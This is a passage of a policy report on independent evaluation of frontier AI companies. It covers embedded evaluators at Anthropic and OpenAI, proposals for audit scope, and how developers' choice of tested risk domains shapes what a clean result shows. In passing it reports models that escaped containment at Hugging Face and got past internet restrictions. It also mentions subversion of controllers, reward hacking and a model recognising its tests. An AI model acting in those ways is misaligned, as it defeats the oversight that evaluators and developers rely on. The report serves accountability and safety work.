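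The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships affected some of its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report is therefore more useful for judging the industry than for identifying which of the four had the weakest safeguards.

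### The promises of September 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage on evaluators. Amodei wanted every leading company to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process.

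OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access on 12 September. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support.

Amodei had thus outlined the evaluators' topics before they arrived. His outline covers misalignment broadly, but it includes biology, manipulation and harm to users only if Anthropic has made commitments about them. Like Illinois's auditors, evaluators who check whether a company follows its own rules may never examine a risk that those rules omit.

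Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge, as Anthropic summarises it, is much looser than Altman's. A company could probably meet the Accord's pledge by hiring a firm to run a conventional test of one risk.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace, and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

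Anthropic does not pay for the work. METR accepts no compensation for any of its risk assessments and turns down donations from employees of leading AI companies. It does use large amounts of free computing credit from developers, which it needs for its tests.

METR seems to have considerable say over which questions it examines. It has published a proposal for assessing developers on alignment, control (whether a company's agents could cause serious harm without being caught), and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Its first major report on Anthropic after the announcement covered the last of these.

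The arrangement has changed considerably since an earlier check of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September (METR, 2026). The agreement for that check covered only the model's ability to do AI research. METR had ten business days of API access and ran a small number of tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text.

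The rules on publication have improved. According to the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its model architectures. Under the same terms, METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, but may not reveal what was removed. However, EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides whether material falls into these categories.

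METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. METR had read a private version of the risk report and extensive other private data. An evaluator who had only tested the models through an API would have found it hard to challenge Anthropic on this point, because much of the evidence about how AI affects a company's research is inside the company.

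According to the other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a legitimate concern, since a description of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help a rival do the same. But removing the evidence also means the public has to trust METR on the most important points. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. METR did at least publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

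METR also states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both reports, which is much broader than the categories announced in October. METR says its latest assessment exercise ran from August to October, so the work may have started under older terms. The next report should show which rule applies now.

### Accenture and SecureBio

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator a month before the METR announcement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

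Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or governments, but that neither source exists yet. It aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding.

Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture is too large to depend on its evaluation fees, unlike a small specialist with one customer. But it sells its clients help with Claude, and a damaging report about Claude would hurt that business. METR has much less money than Accenture but fewer conflicts of interest.

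Much less is public about SecureBio, which Anthropic also names as an evaluator. Its speciality suggests it will examine biological risks, and it is unclear who pays for the work. Anthropic is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which would have an unusually good reason to examine a developer's containment closely because it was the victim of an escaped model.

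### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which define quite precisely what each organisation is to assess.

Apollo has the largest published plan. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work within OpenAI for four months, compared with the three days Apollo had to test GPT-6 Astra. They will investigate subversion, which means a model secretly working against the people or systems that control it. Apollo will check four claims:

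- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason about subversion, someone could detect it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. The search will include failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. "Within the selected run", METR can "independently set assessment priorities", so it can follow up surprises, but only inside a boundary it has agreed with OpenAI. METR had already stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring and has provisionally agreed to assess it again.

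*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review by Transluce, a research group that builds tools for studying AI behaviour. The review examines how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. This is close to a methodology review, with the advantage that the reviewers work on site.

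Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he is probably right. The Frontier Model Forum would call it supplementation. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little independent evidence about them.

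Apollo will publish two reports, which will describe any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for removals because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

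This rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also weakens one of the main benefits of working inside a company. An employee who mentions a problem over lunch may be the only person who knows about it. Apollo would then need to find other evidence, and it may not have the access to do so.

Altman had promised more than the pilot provides. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and their subjects, but says the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's commitment.

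Apollo has since complained about its access too. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. A four-month investigation that reached no definite answer would still be useful if Apollo explained what further access it had needed.

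### GovAI's proposal

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, published the most detailed proposal for how to run these assessments. They recommend that evaluators examine at least three areas:

- internal agent monitoring, including whether it covers the agents' important actions and whether staff respond properly to its warnings
- security controls and permissions, meaning what the company stops its agents from doing and whether they can get around this
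- model alignment throughout a model's life, including whether today's methods are likely to work on more capable models

They chose these three areas because they are central to the risks from a company's internal use of AI, evaluators could start on them soon, and outsiders can hardly examine them without this kind of access. The Hugging Face incident involved at least the second area, since the models got past restrictions on their internet access.

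The evaluators would work continuously so that they could see whether a fix still worked a few months later. They would start with the same access as employees who do similar work. They could then ask for anything else, and the company would have to either provide it or give them a specific reason for refusing.

The last GovAI rule, which requires a company to justify withholding a document, would do the most to let evaluators choose their own questions. With a fixed list of permitted data, an evaluator who finds something odd has to negotiate for anything not on the list. A company could still invent a reason to refuse, so the proposal would be stronger if evaluators also published a list of refused requests, in general terms where necessary.

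At least every quarter, the evaluators would publish a detailed report covering its scope, findings, evidence and limitations, and any recommendations the company has not yet acted on. The company could remove sensitive information under narrow rules, and the evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and the company would publish its response.

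Embedded assessments also have drawbacks. Evaluators on site will inevitably see trade secrets unrelated to their work, and staff have to spend time helping them. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising the evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before they join a competitor. These drawbacks seem manageable, given that inspectors already work on site at banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses. But those inspectors have legal powers, while evaluators at an AI company are there by invitation, which the company can still withdraw.

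The three areas are a minimum, and Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to expand later, partly to find risks nobody has thought of. But companies often treat a minimum as a complete list. A company that covered only these three areas could host evaluators all year without letting any of them look at biology, manipulation or harm to users.

### Independence and evidence

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

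The point about authority is hard to dispute, since Anthropic could end the arrangement. The point about staff is also fair. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, so six people at one company is a large commitment for METR, but they are still a tiny team compared with the company they are assessing.

The evidence on independence is more mixed. METR's admission that it left out unflattering claims in the spring supports Gyges. But in November METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold and told readers that most of its best evidence was missing. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please its host probably wouldn't have done either.

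The Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026) relays similar worries from critics, who point to conflicts of interest in financial auditing and want stronger government supervision. It also reports that Anthropic was preparing to go public at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion and had devoted much of its investor presentation to safety. Unless the findings become public, a resident evaluator is good publicity for a company in that position, whatever the evaluator finds.

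Another objection is that access may not produce reliable knowledge, because an evaluator could read all of a company's documents and still not know how to estimate risk from them. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that placing evaluators inside companies produces useful results.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, largely agrees in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra says it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because there is no settled way to measure whether an advanced model might try to escape human control. Companies also don't usually make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told a conference in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes.

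These are good reasons to publish more of the evidence so that other researchers can debate what it means, but weaker reasons to delay embedded assessments, because evaluators will probably develop better methods faster with real data from inside a company. For now, METR's judgement that a risk is low is a well-informed expert's opinion, and readers shouldn't treat it like a bank's audited accounts.

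### The domains these evaluators cover

The new arrangements mostly concern one kind of risk:

| Company | Evaluator | Subject | People and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Loss of control, including the speed-up of AI research | Six people, ongoing |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Weaknesses in new models, alignment, safeguards | Five years |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Probably biology | Unclear |
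| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Subversion by models | Six people, four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in one training run; monitoring | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Internal workings of models in training | Unclear |

All four of OpenAI's assessors work on alignment or on the safeguards against misaligned models. OpenAI chose that focus for its first phase, but the assessors would probably have chosen something similar. METR's stated purpose is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of AI, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) deals specifically with loss of control from scheming. With complete freedom, these organisations would do better work on the same subject.

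Apollo's principles could reinforce this. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims, which gives tests a clear target and makes vague claims easier to expose. But if a developer makes no claim about manipulation, an evaluator working this way has no reason to test for it. The developer's claims would then limit which risks evaluators test, much as its list of tracked categories does in system cards.

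There is a good case for starting with loss of control. The incidents of 2026 made it urgent, and outsiders can study it properly only from inside a company, while SecureBio can learn a lot about a model's knowledge of viruses through an API. But the first phase leaves a gap in this field at OpenAI, because none of the four projects focuses on AI self-improvement, the tracked category for which OpenAI listed no outside test of GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. METR has studied how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, but its two planned assessments at OpenAI concern alignment and monitoring.

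Inside access would also help with some risks other than loss of control. A clinical psychologist would need it to check OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in mental distress. A specialist in influence operations would need it too, because only OpenAI can see most attempts to use its models for political manipulation. Charnock and colleagues expect that companies will need several evaluation organisations as assessments broaden. The usual specialists are unlikely to propose work on these two subjects, so a company would have to look beyond them.

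## What a claim of external evaluation establishes

Calling a model "externally evaluated" establishes only that somebody outside the company examined something about it. Anthropic and OpenAI could both truthfully say this of their next models, and so could a developer that had hired one firm for a week to test for biological risks. How much the phrase should reassure readers about the risks that weren't tested depends largely on how the developer chose which ones to test, as a simple calculation can show.

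### A clean result in one domain

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model has two risk domains, and each has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw. A flaw in one doesn't change the chance of a flaw in the other. An outside evaluator tests one of the two domains. The test finds a flaw 80% of the time if there is one, and it never gives a false alarm. The evaluator finds no flaw.

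Before the test, the chance that both domains are sound is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the chance of at least one flaw is 36%. Out of 1,000 such models, an average of 640 have no flaw, 320 have a flaw in one domain and 40 have flaws in both. The table shows how many models in each group would get a clean result.

| | Developer picks at random | Developer sends the sounder domain | Developer sends the weaker domain |
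|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw (640 models) | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| One flaw (320 models) | 192 | 320 | 64 |
| Two flaws (40 models) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| All clean results | 840 | 968 | 712 |
| Clean results despite a flaw | 200 | 328 | 72 |
| Chance that a flaw remains | 24% | 34% | 10% |

If the developer picks the domain at random, the evaluator tests the flawed domain in 160 of the 320 models with one flaw, and misses the flaw in 20% of those, or 32. The other 160 pass because the evaluator tested their sound domain, so 192 models with one flaw pass in total. Of the 40 models with two flaws, 8 also pass. Altogether, 200 of the 840 models with clean results have a flaw, or about 24%.

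If developers know of any flaws and submit the sounder domain for testing, all 320 models with one flaw pass. Of the 968 models that pass in total, 328 (34%) have a flaw, so readers learn almost nothing from the test. If developers submit the weaker domain instead, only 64 of the 320 pass, and 72 of the 712 passing models (10%) have a flaw.

A better test would not solve this problem. A test that never missed a flaw would reduce the chance to zero for a developer that sent the weaker domain, but only from 34% to 33% for one that sent the sounder domain. Testing both domains with the original test would leave a 9% chance, only slightly lower than if the weaker one were tested alone. A developer that honestly used its knowledge to choose the domain could therefore save evaluators a lot of work.

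Real developers seldom know for certain where the flaws are, so the true figure will usually be somewhere between the extremes. Flaws can also occur together, for instance when one weak safeguard protects both domains. In that case, a clean result in one domain is mildly reassuring about the other.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that models near or past a capability threshold might benefit from heavier outside testing, which in effect means having outsiders test the domains where the model is less safe. OpenAI did this when it had outsiders test GPT-6 Astra's hacking, the ability it rated Critical. But a developer can also unintentionally choose the domains where its model is safer, because it has probably worked hardest on the risks that already have good tests, and evaluators for those risks are the easiest to find.

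### Evidence about how the developer chose

Outsiders rarely know a developer's motives. A reader who thinks the developer was equally likely to choose the sounder or the weaker domain should estimate 24%, the same as if the domain had been picked at random. A series of published results gives the reader a little more evidence.

In the example, a developer that always sends the weaker domain gets a bad result for 288 of 1,000 models, compared with 32 for a developer that always sends the sounder one. A bad result is nine times as likely to come from the first developer. A clean result is much weaker evidence, because it is only 1.4 times as likely to come from the second. A reader who started undecided between the two would need five clean results in a row to become 82% confident that the developer was sending its sounder domains. Even then, the developer might make safer models than the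 example assumes.

By this reasoning, OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing unfavorable results in its system cards, such as the UK institute's jailbreak of GPT-5. OpenAI evidently doesn't limit outside testing to areas where it expects to do well. But these results don't help readers judge the domains that no outsider tested.

### How the list changes the coverage

Coverage, the share of listed risk domains that outsiders have tested, depends on who writes the list. If outsiders have tested four of eight domains, coverage is 50%. If the developer then drops one of the untested domains from the list, coverage rises to four of seven, or 57%, without any new test.

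If outside evaluators test four of a developer's eight risk domains, the developer can raise that share from 50% without any new testing. Merging two untested domains into one gives four out of seven, or 57%, and splitting a tested domain in two gives five out of nine, or 56%. Adding a new risk before finding an evaluator for it lowers the share to four out of nine, or 44%, so the measure penalises a company for acknowledging the risk.

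None of these changes makes the model safer. With eight domains and the same invented figures as before, the chance of at least one flaw is 83% before testing. Clean results in four randomly chosen domains lower it only to 66%, however the developer arranges its list.

GPT-5.5 is a real example of this effect. Outside evaluators tested its capabilities in two of OpenAI's three tracked categories, or 67%. The same tests would have covered two of the four categories on OpenAI's 2023 list, which still included persuasion. OpenAI gave other reasons for shortening the list, and there is no sign that it considered coverage, since it doesn't publish a coverage figure.

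A list that the developer does not control, such as the four specified risks in the EU Code, would remove most of this problem. Even with a fixed list, three days of testing would count the same toward coverage as three months. The earlier table of system cards has the same weakness, so it is a better guide to what is missing than to how well outsiders tested the rest.

### How SOC 2 reports handle scope

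Companies that store other people's data face a similar question from their customers. Many answer it with a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines the company's controls, such as its rules about who can log in to a database. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria, which fall into five categories:

- security
- availability, meaning whether the service is running when customers need it
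- processing integrity, meaning whether the system handles data completely and accurately
- confidentiality
- privacy

Security is the standard part of a SOC 2 report, and the client chooses which other categories to add. A payroll company might add processing integrity. The report must describe the system and name the categories the auditor examined. If the client relies on another firm's data centre, the report must also make clear whether the auditor examined that firm's controls.

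The client does not have to explain why it left out a category. This matters less than it would in AI, because anyone can look up the five categories. A customer who receives a report on security alone can see that the auditor did not examine privacy, and can ask for a fuller report or buy from someone else.

Financial auditing also has rules for missing evidence. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites these rules as a precedent for drawing adverse inferences when an AI company refuses access without good reason. The proposal is somewhat stricter, since a financial auditor who lacks evidence does not have to assume the worst. But under either approach, readers would learn that evidence was missing.

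The comparison with SOC 2 fails in three ways. AI developers have no agreed list of domains to test, so a reader who knows which domains outsiders tested still cannot tell which ones they left out. An accountant checks known controls against written criteria, while an AI evaluator may be looking for an ability that nobody has anticipated. Finally, a business that dislikes a supplier's SOC 2 report can take its data elsewhere, but people who might die in an epidemic that a model helped to start may not be customers, so they may have no business to withdraw.

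Companies advertise that they are "SOC 2 compliant" without naming the categories their audit covered, and they usually share the report only under a confidentiality agreement. Developers would probably also say "externally evaluated" without naming the risks tested, even if every evaluator wrote an excellent report.

### Audit cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for reporting the background to an AI evaluation. An audit card has six parts: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

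The researchers then scored 20 existing reports on advanced models, some by developers and some by outsiders, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive):

| Part of the audit card | Average score |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the auditors evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Justification of choices | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors are | 0.75 |
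| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity of the process | 0.15 |

Integrity here means how the developer or client selected the auditors and who paid them. Seventeen of the 20 reports gave no information about this. All seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes scored zero, although these organisations care more about independence than most. Readers need to know about selection to judge a clean result, as the probability example shows. The scores measure only disclosure, so a poor evaluation could score well if the report described it fully.

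An audit card would help readers identify untested domains only indirectly. It describes one evaluation, and its scope section covers details such as whether the auditors tested a model alone or with the software around it. Auditors who had tested for biological risks could complete every section properly without mentioning manipulation. They would explain how the developer chose them as auditors, but not how it chose biology as the domain. A reader with all the cards for a model could find the untested domains by comparing the cards with a separate list of risk domains.

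The EvalEval Coalition, a network of more than 500 people who study AI evaluation, has a database that makes gaps easier to see. When a developer has published no score, its Evaluation Cards leave the cell empty and never fill it with an estimate. The coalition treats an empty cell as "a claim not made", not as an error. The same approach would work well for risk domains. An empty cell for manipulation would show that nobody had reported an outside test of it, but not why.

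### The frontier auditing proposal

Brundage and colleagues go much further. They want private auditors with access to confidential information to assess whole companies, covering four categories of risk. They also compared these categories with existing rules:

| Risk category | Examples | Company policies | California and New York laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Cyberattack, weapons, fraud | Partly included | Partly included | Included |
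| Unintended behaviour | Deleting critical files, loss of control | Partly included | Partly included | Included |
| Information security | Theft of a model or of customers' data | Included | Included | Included |
| Emergent social phenomena | Emotional dependence, psychosis, self-harm | Partly included | Not included | Partly included |

The fourth category would give outsiders a reason to examine the harms to users that developers' invited testers have mostly missed. The researchers checked their categories against the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The categories covered every case that involved an advanced general-purpose model and caused very significant harm. This is useful evidence that the list is broad enough for today's known harms, but past incidents can't show whether the list covers new ones. The researchers deliberately leave out slow structural changes,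 such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

The proposal also defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be:

| Level | Time | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One system through an API, with some private information | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the system's internal workings, plus internal documents and staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
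| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and any area of concern | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, including hardware, to detect deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

The researchers recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

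The lower assurance levels mostly measure how deep an audit goes, not how many risks it covers. METR's review of the sabotage report was careful, but it covered only sabotage. If Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4 had "passed an AAL-1 audit", readers would not have known that the audit left out biological weapons. The level itself implies broad scope only at AAL-3, where the auditor can investigate any area of concern. Any public statement of an assurance level should therefore also name the risks audited.

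Brundage and colleagues would require an audit report to state which risk categories, or which parts of them, the auditor assessed, and to list any exclusions with the reason for each, such as a lack of resources, irrelevance or refused access. They warn that a narrow scope can let a company meet its commitments "in form but not in substance", and they want auditors to be free to widen the scope during an audit.

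It is less clear how much of this the public would see. The researchers want a public summary that includes the scope, but they also write that details about the scope would often be unsuitable for publication. These positions are compatible if the summary names the domains and exclusions but omits the attack scenarios. Readers gain far more than criminals do from a list of untested domains. A company might object that the list shows criminals where to try, but that risk is small because anyone can already try a public model in any domain.

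*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version of the same principle. The record of each assessment would list everything the reviewers excluded and explain how this limits their conclusion. A finding would apply only to the version, setting and uses they had examined, not to a developer or a family of models in general.

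They would also have lawmakers, rather than developers or evaluators, choose what to test by setting criteria for which systems need an independent assessment. Those criteria would settle which uses of AI need scrutiny, but somebody would still have to list the risks for each use.

In September 2026, California passed a law that lets the state designate verification organisations. The law does not require developers to use them. A designation could help readers judge whether an evaluator is competent and independent, but a designated evaluator could still have tested only one domain.

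### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to 4 December 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its conditions. Evaluators need enough model access, computing power and time, as well as autonomy over the scope of the evaluation, the methods and the presentation of the results. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest and that their pay must not depend on what they find.

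These conditions would have improved several of the tests OpenAI commissioned, such as Apollo Research's three-day test of GPT-6 Astra. But AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a particular evaluation, so every outside test of a model could meet them while half of the model's risk domains went untested. The condition that evaluators have autonomy over scope helps a little. It would support a biology evaluator's request to investigate if they noticed that a model was unusually manipulative, but virologists are unlikely to look for manipulation.

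In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum came closer to a rule about coverage. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks each company to bring in several evaluation organisations "across a range of priority risk areas". A company could still decide which areas have priority. The letter also says that these evaluators should have no other significant business with the company. Accenture would struggle to meet this condition because it helps clients adopt Claude.

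Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 makes evaluations look independent when the industry has clearly captured them. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and AEF-1 cannot remove evaluators' fear that a company will not invite them back if they are critical.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in November 2026 while its staff were working there, so "clearly captured" is too strong a description of an evaluator like METR. But the fear of losing access is realistic, and it may affect the choice of domains more than the findings. An evaluator that plays down a dangerous result may be found out later, a risk it doesn't run by keeping quiet about a developer's refusal to let it test for manipulation.

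Adan and colleagues object that standards like AEF-1 were drafted mostly by organisations that already had the necessary resources. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government institutes. In these cases, evaluators who designed tests but did not control computing power or model access never achieved more than partial independence.

In one joint test, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the test, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. The list of participating countries alone does not show who chose the harms and the scoring.

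Adan and colleagues suggest that each participant in a joint test should lead the testing for at least one category of harm. A developer could adapt this idea by letting one of its evaluators choose a domain without the developer's approval. The developer could not steer that test towards a domain where it already knew its model was safe, so a test that found no problems would be stronger evidence of safety.

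### Audit-washing

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own evaluations and on outside assessors the companies have selected. This is close to true for tests before release, but "entirely" exaggerates, because CAISI tested DeepSeek's models without an invitation and academics regularly study public models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most consequential risks and protect AI companies more than people.

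Audit-washing is the use of an outside evaluation to make a product or company seem more thoroughly checked than it is. If outside experts ran only a biology test on a model, its developer can truthfully announce, "independent experts tested our model," but many readers will assume that the experts looked at everything important.

A gap in outside testing is not enough to prove audit-washing, since the developer may have had no suitable evaluator or no usable test. Better evidence would be:

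- a public claim that is broader than the test behind it
- internal documents showing that staff knew of a weakness in one domain and steered evaluators towards another
- an evaluator's offer to test a domain, which the company refused without a good reason before advertising its outside testing
- a domain or an evaluator that disappeared from the programme after a bad result

Outsiders can find the first kind of evidence by comparing an announcement with the evaluator's report. The second and third usually require an employee or evaluator to speak up, or an auditor with access to internal records. The fourth is partly visible from outside but easy to misread. For example, the lack of an outside test of self-improvement for GPT-5.5 can look suspicious, even though METR's findings on GPT-5 were reassuring and OpenAI therefore had no bad result to avoid repeating.

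The other doubtful cases are also weak. xAI vaguely mentioned outside testing of Grok 4, but to support a claim about cyberattack, not about safety in general. Anthropic cited external testing of Claude Opus 4.6 even though Apollo had not finished its work, but it had disclosed Apollo's decision in the system card, which a company trying to mislead the public would probably not have done.

OpenAI's current pilot would be a clearer case of audit-washing if OpenAI later cited Apollo's presence as evidence that its models cannot act against users, but did not mention the limits on access that Apollo has complained about. So far there is no sign of this.

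### A disclosure that includes the gaps

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a page from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators state which risks they are testing for and where their results apply. Only the developer can do the same for a whole model, because only the developer knows every test it commissioned or decided against. This disclosure would take about a page. It should use the same list of domains for every model and explain each gap with a reason that others can check.

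Here is a disclosure for an invented model:

| Domain | Outside test before release | Result, or reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Specialist firm, 20 working days, with and without safeguards | Below the developer's threshold for biology. The firm had no chemist and did not test chemistry. |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Government laboratory, near-final version | Secret. The laboratory asked for no changes. |
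| Cyberattack | Government institute, 15 working days, release version | One jailbreak. The developer has repaired the fault, but the institute has not retested it. |
| Deception and sabotage | Nonprofit, three working days, with the model's full reasoning | No conclusion, because the model recognised most of the tests. |
| AI self-improvement | None | The two evaluators the developer approached had no staff available. One will review the developer's methods in March. |
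| Manipulation | None | The developer did not look for an evaluator. Its own tests show that this model is more persuasive than the last one. |
| Emotional dependence and self-harm | None | Evaluators would need to see users' conversations, and the developer has not yet agreed privacy rules with them. |
| Bias | None | The developer left this to researchers who can test the public version. It will give them free access from the day of release. |

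Notes to the disclosure:

- Outsiders tested four of the eight domains and reached a conclusion in three.
- The developer chose all four domains. The evaluators chose their own methods, but the developer supplied the list of forbidden requests for the cyberattack test.
- The nonprofit asked for two more weeks to test for deception. The developer refused because it did not want to delay the release.
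- The developer has not removed, merged or split any domain since its previous model.
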